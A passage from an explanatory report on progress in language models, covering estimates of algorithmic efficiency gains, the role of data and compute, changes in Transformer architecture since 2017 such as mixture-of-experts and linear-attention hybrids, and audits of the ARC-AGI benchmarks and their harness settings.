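| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes tested, plus mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's, and the team suggests better data, tokenisation, errors in the exponents or many small inventions as possible reasons. These percentages leave out the growth in compute. Combined with Ho's millionfold increase in compute, the table implies that compute supplied roughly 63 per cent of the overall improvement, the move from the LSTM to the Transformer 27 per cent, and everything else 10 per cent. The 27 per cent also depended on compute, because the same move would have given only about a sevenfold gain at 10^16 FLOPs.

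### Progress depends on the comparison

Suppose researchers had invented nothing after the Transformer and trained a larger one every year. The gain over an LSTM trained with the same compute would grow each year, but there would be no gain over the previous year's Transformer scaled up to the same compute.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gains in algorithmic efficiency for a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with ever more compute. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by about 63 per cent a year. But they are always twice as efficient as dense Transformers, which use all their weights for every token, so the yearly improvement over those is zero. Algorithmic efficiency can therefore grow at a steady exponential rate through one old invention and increasing compute.

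Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses this result to argue that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of Ho's method. He treats the Transformer with well-chosen training settings, including the Chinchilla correction, as the one important idea. He thinks all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year. That figure covers mixture-of-experts, the small changes that Gundlach's team tested and a rough allowance for ones the team left out, such as Muon, a newer alternative to AdamW. He leaves out better data, reinforcement learning and methods that let models handle longer texts, which he considers important but hard to express as efficiency.

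A reader of his post doubted that Ho's method would go wrong in this way, because the dataset includes models of many sizes and dates. If later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should find no progress. This would be a good defence if compute and date varied independently, but later models nearly always used more compute. The reader conceded that this makes the two effects difficult to separate.

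### How far to trust the reconstruction

The largest LSTMs in these experiments used about 10^17 FLOPs, so the 352-fold figure requires extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the gap between the two exponents. With the predicted loss held fixed at 10^16 FLOPs, changing the gap by a quarter in either direction moved the total from 3,360-fold to between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. Earlier versions of the paper gave other totals, including 6,930-fold. The Transformer was the largest contributor in all of them, so the ranking is more reliable than the multiples.

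The choice of LSTM also matters. The team used a plain, single-layer version and admits that more tuning at every size might have narrowed the gap. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modernised LSTM, the xLSTM, reached lower training loss than Transformers for the same compute, and that its advantage grew with longer texts. If that holds at commercial scale, recurrent networks need not improve more slowly than Transformers as compute grows, and the team's comparison overstates the advantage of attention. However, the team's experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers tend to do better relative to LSTMs on longer ones.

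The reconstruction also stops in 2023. Another reader of Byrnes's post listed techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the ablations did not cover, and a member of Gundlach's team replied that those techniques were outside the period the team was trying to explain.

Mixture-of-experts falls within the period, and the twofold gain the team took from other papers may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two scaling studies, one with an estimate of sevenfold at 10^22 FLOPs and the other with an estimate of twentyfold at 10^20. In both, the gain grows with compute. Using seven instead of two in the table would raise the total to about 11,800-fold and cut the Transformer's share from 72 to 63 per cent.

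### A small test can reject the better design

A gain that grows with scale can start below 1. In a made-up example, the old design's error above the floor is C^(−0.05) and the new design's is 1.5 × C^(−0.10), where C is compute in units of 10^15 FLOPs.

The two curves cross where C^0.05 = 1.5, so C = 1.5^20, which is about 3,300, or 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs. To match the old design's error at C, the new design needs compute of 1.5^10 × √C, or about 57.7 × √C, so its compute-equivalent gain is √C / 57.7.

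| Compute (FLOPs) | Old design's error above the floor | New design's error above the floor | Gain of the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 10^19 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 10^20 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 5.5 |
| 10^21 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 17 |

A researcher who compares the designs only at 10^18 FLOPs will find that the new one needs nearly twice as much compute, and will probably drop it. At 10^21 FLOPs, the new design would have been 17 times as efficient. She could foresee this by running both designs at several smaller sizes, because each tenfold increase in compute cuts the old design's error by 11 per cent and the new one's by 21 per cent.

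The Transformer, by contrast, was ahead of the LSTM in any test that researchers were likely to run. Gundlach's fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern Transformer cross at roughly 10^13 FLOPs, which a modern AI chip can perform in under a second. Small tests were misleading only about how large the Transformer's lead would become.

Experiments on other designs suggest that small tests can miss a real difference. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested Transformers with an added layer type called Canon. The differences between architectures were barely visible at a scale academic groups can manage, with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion pretraining tokens. At 8 billion weights, models with Canon layers consistently needed about 30 per cent fewer training tokens. Even the smaller run would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOPs, eight times the largest compute budget in ArchSpace's first phase.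 But tests on models about 80 times smaller had predicted several of the differences, using artificial tasks that each isolate one skill. If that works for other designs, researchers could spot a promising architecture without huge amounts of compute.

Many useful ideas don't need much compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute their inventors had used. Half of them would still have been possible if no project could use more compute than the training of GPT-2, or more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. However, this count gives small and large improvements equal weight. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found that some improvements help without large amounts of compute, but that the most important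 ones tend to depend on it.

### A recent attempt to change the slope

Some designs have a steeper scaling curve than the Transformer, at least on a small scale. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers that gain layers partway through training. They reasoned that networks learn simple patterns first, so extra depth helps more later. They tuned the settings separately for each design and budget, because a poor training recipe can itself flatten a curve.

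The growing network matched an ordinary Transformer with 1.55 times less compute at 10^20 FLOPs and about 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10^21. The projected saving at 10^25 FLOPs is 2.7 times. A simpler change, which rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back an earlier layer's output, needed 1.25 times less compute at 10^20 FLOPs, and that saving also grew with scale.

This contradicts the common view that changes to a Transformer can shift its curve but never change the slope. The change in slope is small, though. The projected gain rises by about 12 per cent for every tenfold increase in compute, whereas the Transformer's gain over the LSTM rises by about 90 per cent. If the trend continued, the growing network would need about twelve more tenfold increases beyond 10^25 FLOPs before its gain reached tenfold. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the slope can be changed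 than that anyone has found a successor to the Transformer.

### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that people often credit algorithms with gains that came from better training data. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered text, examples written by paid experts, and synthetic data aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. For example, he says Qwen3 does vastly better than Llama 2 with almost the same architecture and training setup.

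Millidge suggested a simple test, training an old and a new recipe on an old and a new dataset with the same compute. In September 2026, researchers ran a larger version of this test. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOPs, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of improvements in data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of improvements in recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The recipes included the training rule and its settings as well as the architecture, so the gain from architecture alone was probably smaller than 3.7-fold.

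The two gains did not multiply. Going from the oldest recipe and data to the newest gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, instead of the 44-fold that multiplication would give. All the recipes were already Transformers, so the experiment began after the largest step in Gundlach's table. The models were also small, and small models may benefit more from careful data selection because they cannot absorb much text. Many recipe changes were meant to keep very large training runs stable, which helps little at 10^19 FLOPs.

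The result is hard to compare with the earlier estimates because it is based on benchmark scores, while they are based on loss. A model trained on textbooks may answer more exam questions without predicting ordinary web pages any better, so measuring only loss will miss much of what better data adds. A small improvement in loss also may not mean a better model. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model the Russian technology company trained from scratch, found that loss on unseen text of the same type was a poor guide to how models would rank on benchmarks.

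Byrnes reached a similar division by a rougher method. Nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2's benchmark performance for $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might come from 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold better use of the chips and 8-fold better data. Apart from the hardware figure, these are guesses chosen to fit the total, and he says he has never trained a language model. The breakdown shows that a 600-fold saving doesn't require a 600-fold improvement in algorithms.

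Gains in commercial models are harder to split, because their makers keep data and methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) used a regression to divide rising scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, among model size, progress shared by the whole industry, and methods specific to each company. From Meta's Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, the logarithm of the odds of answering correctly rose by 2.5, and shared progress explains 0.7 of that. For smaller models that reached a fixed score, shared progress and company methods mattered about equally. A company's own methods could include a new architecture or better data, and the regression cannot separate the two.

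### Reasoning training and the wider estimates

In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess was that better algorithms and better data together cut the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. The published estimates he collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and he warned that his own guess might change from day to day.

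The faster rate includes what developers do after pretraining. Early reasoning models, which learned to work through a problem before answering, did about as well on science and mathematics benchmarks as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. That tenfold gain is roughly the most Byrnes allows for refinements to the core algorithm since 2018. But it came from reinforcement learning, not from a new network design, and it makes each answer more expensive because the model writes much more before it replies. Outsiders cannot estimate a yearly rate for this type of training because companies publish too little about the compute it takes.

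Ho accepts that much of the measured progress may come from a few inventions whose benefits appear at scale, and he criticises how far Gundlach extrapolates. He also doubts that architectural changes could explain a tenfold annual gain in efficiency. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a millionfold difference in efficiency, yet the two designs are not that different. He thinks better data and gains that grow with scale help explain the rate, but he is not sure that even the two together are enough. Models' abilities also improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

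### Rare jumps, or one good design and more compute

These results fit two accounts of the period since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues favour one in which architecture advances through rare transitions separated by long periods of refinement, and they suggest that future progress may similarly depend on fundamentally new designs. On this account, the years since 2017 are an ordinary gap between transitions. The other account is that the Transformer was good enough that developers could keep improving their models with compute and data and had little need for a successor.

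The evidence for rare jumps is weaker than the 72 per cent figure suggests. The period contains only one transition of that size, which is too few to estimate how often they happen. If the higher estimates for mixture-of-experts are right, there was also a second large step, which changed the Transformer without replacing it. The Transformer's own gain looks like a jump only in hindsight, since by the team's own extrapolation it was 77-fold at the scales of 2017 and grew to 352-fold as budgets increased, with no further invention.

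The second account explains more of the record, since compute and data together produced most of the gains in every study that measured them. But it depends on budgets continuing to grow. Forethought calculated from an earlier version of Gundlach's figures that, with compute held at 10^18 FLOPs, algorithmic gains from 2017 to 2025 would have been about 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and nearly all of that smaller gain would have come from the switch to the Transformer. If spending on compute levelled off, developers would lose the automatic improvement from scaling up an existing design, and the small changes researchers have tested would not replace it.

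Larger compute budgets also make it harder to overlook a design whose advantage grows with compute. Forethought notes that at today's scale, a Transformer would still easily beat an LSTM even if it were implemented so badly that it lost most of its advantage. The same should be true of any future design whose lead over the Transformer also grows with compute, provided that someone trains it at a scale where the lead is large.

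## How much the architecture of deployed models has changed since 2017

Companies that release open-weight models publish the trained weights and usually a technical report, so outsiders can check how much the design has changed. The original Transformer was a translation program with six layers to read the source sentence and six to write the translation, and its standard version had about 65 million weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in September 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a main network of 552 billion weights, trained on 45 trillion tokens, that can take in up to a million tokens at once.

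The two models have the same basic structure, but almost every other part has changed. Both are stacks of similar layers. Each layer first uses attention to collect information from other tokens, then passes each token separately through a small network called the feed-forward block. Each step adds its result to the token's residual stream, a running list of numbers that the next layer takes as input.

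| Component | Transformer of 2017 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Layer normalisation after each operation | RMS normalisation before it | Steadier training |
| Activation function | ReLU | SwiGLU | Slightly lower loss |
| Position encoding | Waves added to the input | Rotary encoding | Lower loss, longer texts |
| Feed-forward block | One block for all tokens | Mixture of experts | More capability per FLOP |
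| Attention | All tokens | Recent tokens and a selected few older ones | Lower cost, longer texts |
| Residual stream | One | Several in parallel | Capability |
| Lookup tables | None | 196 billion extra weights | Capability for little extra compute |
| Optimiser | Adam | Mostly Muon | Faster, steadier training |

### What the parts do

Normalisation and activation have changed little. SwiGLU has replaced ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others alone, and RMS normalisation has replaced layer normalisation. Both replacements are small improvements that held up when Narang's team re-tested them.

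Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to each token's position. The comparison then reflects the distance between two tokens, so words 5 and 8 relate in the same way as words 5,005 and 5,008. Developers still disagree about whether they need it. Alibaba's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that leaving out position encoding made little difference during pretraining, but that after later training the model was much more likely to write without stopping. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model that leaves out position encoding but has recurrent layers, which read tokens in order and so carry some information about position.

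The mixture of experts is a bigger change. DeepSeek's model uses 16 billion of its 552 billion weights, or about 3 per cent, to generate each token, and only 8 billion to process each input token. It can therefore store far more information than a network that does the same amount of computation but uses all its weights for every token.

The wider residual stream and the lookup tables are more recent. Qwen's team split the stream into four branches, with learned gates that set how much each layer reads from each branch. In tests on models with 25 billion weights, 3 billion of them active per token, the average score on nine benchmarks rose from 50.9 to 54.7. One step in the redesign lowered the loss by only 0.002 but raised all nine scores, by two points on average.

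DeepSeek's lookup tables store numbers for sequences of two to four tokens. When a phrase such as "New York City" appears, the model can retrieve the stored numbers from ordinary computer memory instead of computing the information over several layers. Qwen's newest model has similar tables.

The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, is part of the training method, but people often count its gains as architectural. Adam sets a step size for each weight separately. Muon updates a whole matrix of weights together and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. When Qwen's team trained at four times the best learning rate, the loss of their previous design jumped repeatedly, while training stayed stable with the new design and training recipe.

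### Why long texts are expensive

The number of comparisons in full attention grows with the square of the text's length, so a million-token text needs about 500 billion.

When generating text, the model also has to keep a key and a value for every earlier token. The key works as a label, and the value is the information filed under that label. Each new token has a query, and attention compares the query with all the keys to set how much of each value to use. This cache of keys and values grows with every token and takes up the chip's fastest memory.

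DeepSeek's newest model needs 890 bytes of memory per token to store keys and values, and the company's first model needed 437 times as much. For a million-token conversation, that is about 0.9 gigabytes instead of 390. DeepSeek reduced this by compressing the keys and values, sharing them between layers and storing them with less precision. The newest model also selects a limited number of older entries for each query, so writing a token after a million others takes only about a quarter more arithmetic than writing one after 4,000.

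### Three cheap layers for each full one

OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a simpler pattern, which Wang and colleagues describe as three sliding-window layers followed by one full-attention layer. In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Information from further back can reach the token only through the full-attention layers or by passing from window to window over several layers.

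Qwen3.5 uses three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention, which keeps no list of past tokens. It keeps a fixed-size grid of numbers, called the state, and updates it once per token, so each token costs the same to process however long the text is. In its simplest form, linear attention adds every new value to the state, and the entries gradually blur together. Gated DeltaNet corrects the state instead:

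faded state = α × old state

error = new value − value the faded state gives for this key

new state = faded state + β × key × error

A Gated DeltaNet layer calculates α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. The first sets how much of the old state to keep, and the second sets how strongly to write the correction. Suppose the state holds 5 under some key and the text now supplies 8. Simple linear attention would add the two and hold 13. With α = 1 and β = 0.9, Gated DeltaNet calculates an error of 3 and adds 2.7, so it holds 7.7.

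A fixed-size state cannot keep every detail of a long text, such as a telephone number from 300 pages earlier, but the full-attention layers can still retrieve such details. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language models with reinforcement learning, reports that three teams independently settled on three linear layers for each full-attention layer. With one linear layer for each full-attention layer, the cache uses too much memory, and with seven, the model loses too much information. At three to one, the cache uses about a quarter of the memory it would need if every layer used full attention.

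The same work reports that removing the linear layers from Qwen3.5 multiplied its perplexity by more than 35,000, while removing the full-attention layers multiplied it by about 82. These figures exaggerate the difference in importance because the model has three times as many linear layers as full-attention layers and was never trained to work without either type.

### Do hybrids make models better?

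Qwen's team trained three models with 25 billion weights each on 480 billion tokens of text, a larger test than any in ArchSpace.

| Design | Average of nine benchmarks | Mathematics (MATH) | Programming (EvalPlus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 49.9 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
| Sliding-window hybrid | 51.2 | 45.5 | 52.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 53.8 | 54.0 | 49.7 |

The hybrids scored higher on average, which is surprising because they need less computation on long texts. The team cautions that the test does not show which component caused the improvement. The team had also worked on Gated DeltaNet models for several generations, which may have given those models an advantage.

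Yandex found a further gain from Kimi Delta Attention, a variant in which each row of the state fades at its own rate. In tests on models with 5 to 15 billion weights, it lowered the loss by about 0.02 compared with Gated DeltaNet and raised the score on MMLU-Pro by 5 points.

A model that accepts a million tokens may still use them badly. Qwen's team tested whether its newest model could find one of eight similar items in a long conversation. With full attention in every fourth layer, the model scored 94 at 256,000 tokens but only 21 at a million. Replacing those layers with sparse attention, which selects the most relevant blocks of earlier text, made attention 7.6 times as fast at reading a million tokens but raised the score at that length only to 26.

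### How far the new designs have spread

Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, classified the attention designs of models from 14 major families. None of the six models released in 2022 and 2023 was a hybrid, compared with 9 of 25 in 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 in 2026, up to late September. The researchers work for Alibaba and chose the models by hand, so the proportions are rough, but the trend is clear.

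Tan and colleagues do not think the field is converging on one design. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, moved from a hybrid back to full attention and then to a mixture of full and sparse layers. Full attention remains competitive. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 375 billion weights. In its makers' tests, the model came first among open-weight models on two benchmarks and second on eight more. Tan and colleagues list the model as using full attention in every layer, with keys and values shared between groups of attention heads to save memory.

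All eleven of the high-performing open-weight models examined can still look up individual earlier tokens. Five of them also have linear-attention layers. One of the five, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights, so these layers are no longer just a small-scale experiment.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their leading models. Outsiders cannot tell from benchmark scores whether any of these models uses a very different architecture or an ordinary Transformer with more compute. Wang and colleagues complain that even companies that publish their designs rarely describe the experiments behind them. Outsiders can see which ideas these companies adopted, but seldom which ones they rejected, or why.

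### Rivals to the Transformer

State-space models also carry a fixed-size state, but they borrow the update rule from the mathematics of systems that change over time, such as a swinging pendulum. In simplified form, the new state is a matrix times the old state plus another matrix times the new input. Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba of 2023 made the update depend on the input, so that the model could keep some information and discard the rest. In their tests, which went up to 2.8 billion weights, it did better than Transformers of the same size. Later developers mostly combined it with attention. Jamba, for example, has about seven Mamba layers for each attention layer. None of the eleven leading models in Tan's comparison uses a state-space layer, though linear attention does much the same job.

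The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun favours, changes what a network predicts. A language model predicts the next token, and a video generator predicts pixels. A JEPA turns part of a scene into a compact list of numbers and predicts the list for the missing part, so it need not predict details such as the exact position of every leaf. Because the network produces its own targets, it could predict them perfectly by producing the same list for every scene. Designers prevent this by, for example, taking the target from a slowly updated copy of the network.

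Meta trained V-JEPA 2, which has about 1.2 billion weights, on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The news site Transformer reports that a robot using it could move particular objects on command without having seen them before. Planning with such models is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. V-JEPA 2 is built from Transformer layers, so JEPA is mostly a new training objective, and its success would not require a new network design.

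Small recursive models run the same network many times on one problem. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million weights. It starts with a draft answer and a block of working numbers. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the working numbers several times and then uses them to revise the draft. It solved 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

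The Hierarchical Reasoning Model of 2025 had 27 million weights and two linked modules, one slow and one fast, loosely inspired by the brain. ARC Prize ran ablations and found that an ordinary Transformer of similar size did almost as well. Much of the performance came from the outer loop, which repeatedly refined the answer, and from training on altered copies of the puzzles. Lipton and Steinhardt had complained in 2018 about the same mistake of crediting an architecture for gains that came from elsewhere.

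These models also trained on the example pairs from the test puzzles, so they need more training before they can attempt a new puzzle. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) set out to remove that step in *BDH-CQ*. They work mainly at Pathway, a company trying to replace the Transformer. Their model reads a puzzle's examples into a recurrent memory without changing its weights. It then solves the puzzle by repeatedly transforming a large block of numbers, and writes out only the answer. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviewed Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, who described written-out reasoning as something developers glue on top of a Transformer.

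Pathway's BDH-CQ, a model with 150 million weights, solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles (29.5 per cent) with two attempts at each. Its headline cost is $0.0007 per puzzle, about an eleventh that of a small OpenAI model that scored 34.2 per cent. But Pathway calculated its cost from chip time, whereas OpenAI's figure is a retail price. Elsewhere in the paper, a run with the same score costs about $0.0027 per puzzle, which would reduce the advantage to about threefold.

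The score has some outside support. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the 2017 Transformer paper, says in Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* that he replicated the result himself. The paper calls its audit independent, but the auditors are co-authors and had no access to the weights. The puzzles have also been public since 2019, so a hidden set would be a stricter test.

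Engdahl and colleagues also made new puzzles to find the model's limits. After seeing examples with two to four coloured bars, the model sorted five bars almost perfectly but got only 1 of 24 answers right with eight. Important details of the design and training remain secret, so other researchers cannot run the ablations that ARC Prize ran on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Pathway plans to build versions with up to 600 billion weights. Until it publishes results from them, BDH-CQ is evidence only that a different design can solve one kind of puzzle cheaply.

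### One design or two?

DeepSeek treats its changes as refinements. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the previous generation, says the company retained the Transformer and lists upgrades to the residual stream, the attention and the optimiser. A developer can add or remove most of these parts one at a time, as MiniMax did with its hybrid. K2-Horizon uses neither linear nor sparse attention and still competes with the best open models, so those layers do not seem essential to high performance. Every attention layer that reduces computation discards information that full attention keeps, which suggests its main purpose is to save money.

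The main argument that some deployed models already have a new design is that they have brought back recurrence, whose removal distinguished the Transformer in 2017. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 use it in three of every four attention layers, with gates that control forgetting and writing much as an LSTM's do. Recurrence may also let models track whether a count is odd or even. Solar Open 2's linear layers can do this because their state can flip its sign at each step. The perceptron could not track this, and ordinary Transformers do so unreliably on long inputs.

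The reduction in training compute can also be large. Qwen's newest model used about a ninth of the training compute of the company's previous flagship, yet beat it on eight of fourteen benchmarks and trailed it by at most 2.6 points on the others. The Muon optimizer and changes in the training data may account for part of the reduction, so nobody knows how much came from architecture.

Architecture has clearly not stalled in reducing the memory needed for long texts, where a 437-fold cut is far more than a small refinement. The evidence is weaker that architecture has improved what a model can learn from a given amount of compute. Published tests show gains of a few points from each change, in mid-sized models that the developers tested themselves. A smaller cache does little to show that the Transformer's basic design doesn't limit intelligence. The return of recurrence is better evidence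 against a stall, because it changes how the network stores information.

### New abilities without a new network

Much of what models have learned to do since 2024 came from reinforcement learning and tools. Chollet and colleagues consider the invention of reasoning through written-out steps as important as the Transformer, though it required no new architecture. Changes to the software around a model can also raise its scores noticeably. The company Poetiq wrote software that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers, which raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

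DeepSeek reports that it invented no new algorithm for post-training. It created more practice tasks and more simulated environments for tool use. In its own tests, V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on several benchmarks of such tasks, but DeepSeek says a gap remains on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

Architecture and reinforcement learning still affect each other. A model that uses tools rereads long records of what it has done, which is the main reason DeepSeek gives for reducing the cache. Reinforcement learning also requires models to write a great deal of text, so developers can afford more training if each word costs less to produce. A cheaper layer can therefore improve a model's abilities indirectly. But the saving is not guaranteed. *What Broke & Why* recounts how the specialised code for Qwen3.5's linear layers crashed a training run, and concludes that the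 model was hard to train because of the same design that made it cheap to use.

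## Audits of benchmarks and what their scores predict

Outsiders can inspect the design of an open-weight model, but they judge its abilities mostly from benchmark scores, many of which its developer measured. Several organisations have audited the benchmarks and found faulty questions, leaked answers and test software that hid what a model could do, so some scores were too high and others too low. The most instructive case is ARC-AGI, Chollet's series of puzzles.

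### Three versions of ARC-AGI

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, typically has three example pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right within two attempts. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but uses rules with several steps that depend on one another. People need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the launch paper for the third version.

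ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The score depends on how few moves the player makes:

level score = (moves the human baseline needed / moves the AI needed)²

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an AI that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets only 25 per cent of the credit. One that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Each level is also weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first two levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many moves on the third and then gets stuck. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25 per cent, although it finished three of the five levels.

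ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of ten testers finished, so its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games does not mean that a typical person can. Its human baseline for each level is roughly the median among the people who completed that level, which excludes everyone who gave up. On all three versions of the benchmark, individuals average less than 100 per cent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* cites averages of 77 per cent on the public puzzles of the first version and 60 per cent on the second. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games of the third.

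| Version | Average individual | An early top score | Best score by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 77% | about 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 60% | 24% (2025 competition) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 48% | 0.5% (March 2026) | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the harness |

The 20 per cent in the table came from a program that searched through combinations of hand-written rules, an approach that dominated for three more years. In 2024 entrants raised the competition record to 53.5 per cent by briefly training a network on each new puzzle's examples. That December, OpenAI's o3-preview passed 75 per cent, which The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes as a turning point. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5 per cent on the first version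 and above 93 per cent on the second.

The public competition, in which entries run offline on limited hardware, followed about a year later. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in the results of 4 December, four teams passed the 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 needed for the grand prize. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives the top score as 91.25 per cent.

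In early 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* interpreted the two- to threefold drop in scores between the first two versions of ARC-AGI as a fundamental limit on combining rules, because it affected every type of system. By November, the drop had shrunk to under three points for the best models. Some drop is expected at each launch because ARC Prize chooses tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. The time each version stayed hard is more informative. It was about five years for the first, about a year for the second and about six months for the third.

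### Overfitting without memorising

ARC Prize keeps its official test puzzles secret, which should stop models from memorising the answers. But in the report on its 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues argued that leading models had begun to overfit in a new way, through knowledge of the type of puzzle. If the secret puzzles resemble the public ones, a developer can automate the shortcut that Roitblat described, by having a model write new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few of the secret puzzles would be unfamiliar to the model.

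Their evidence was a remark in the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize had given the model grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC's own displays use.

This shows that the model's training data included ARC material. It does not show that anyone trained the model on imitation puzzles, since any training set drawn from the web would probably include the public puzzles. Chollet and colleagues said they could not tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or measure how much it had raised scores. The open competition provides better evidence of training on imitation puzzles because entrants publish their methods. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that the 2025 winners used hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24 per cent.

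In response, ARC Prize kept most of the third version private. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics. ARC Prize also excludes public games from its official leaderboard, and it showed why by releasing a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize cannot check whether a company has trained a closed model on thousands of similar games of its own.

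### One model, two scores

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, although OpenAI says the model had solved open problems in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by OpenAI's researchers, reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only its visible reply. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, roughly 40 screens of a 64-by-64 grid. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn, and in a long game it could no longer see its early moves.

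OpenAI changed two settings without changing the model's weights. It kept the private reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises old material before dropping it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that the new settings match how customers use its models.

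ARC Prize based its choice of a plain harness partly on an experiment. It had hired researchers to build better harnesses around three public games, then tried them on games those researchers had not seen. One harness took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game, but on another the model scored 0 with and without it. ARC Prize concluded that scores from a specially built harness mostly reflect the intelligence of the people who built it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a standard setup without company-specific features keeps comparisons fair. The article also describes a dispute about whether that setup was neutral, since ARC Prize may have reached OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

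In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games, which outsiders cannot see but which pass through company servers during testing. The "provider adapter" in the table keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
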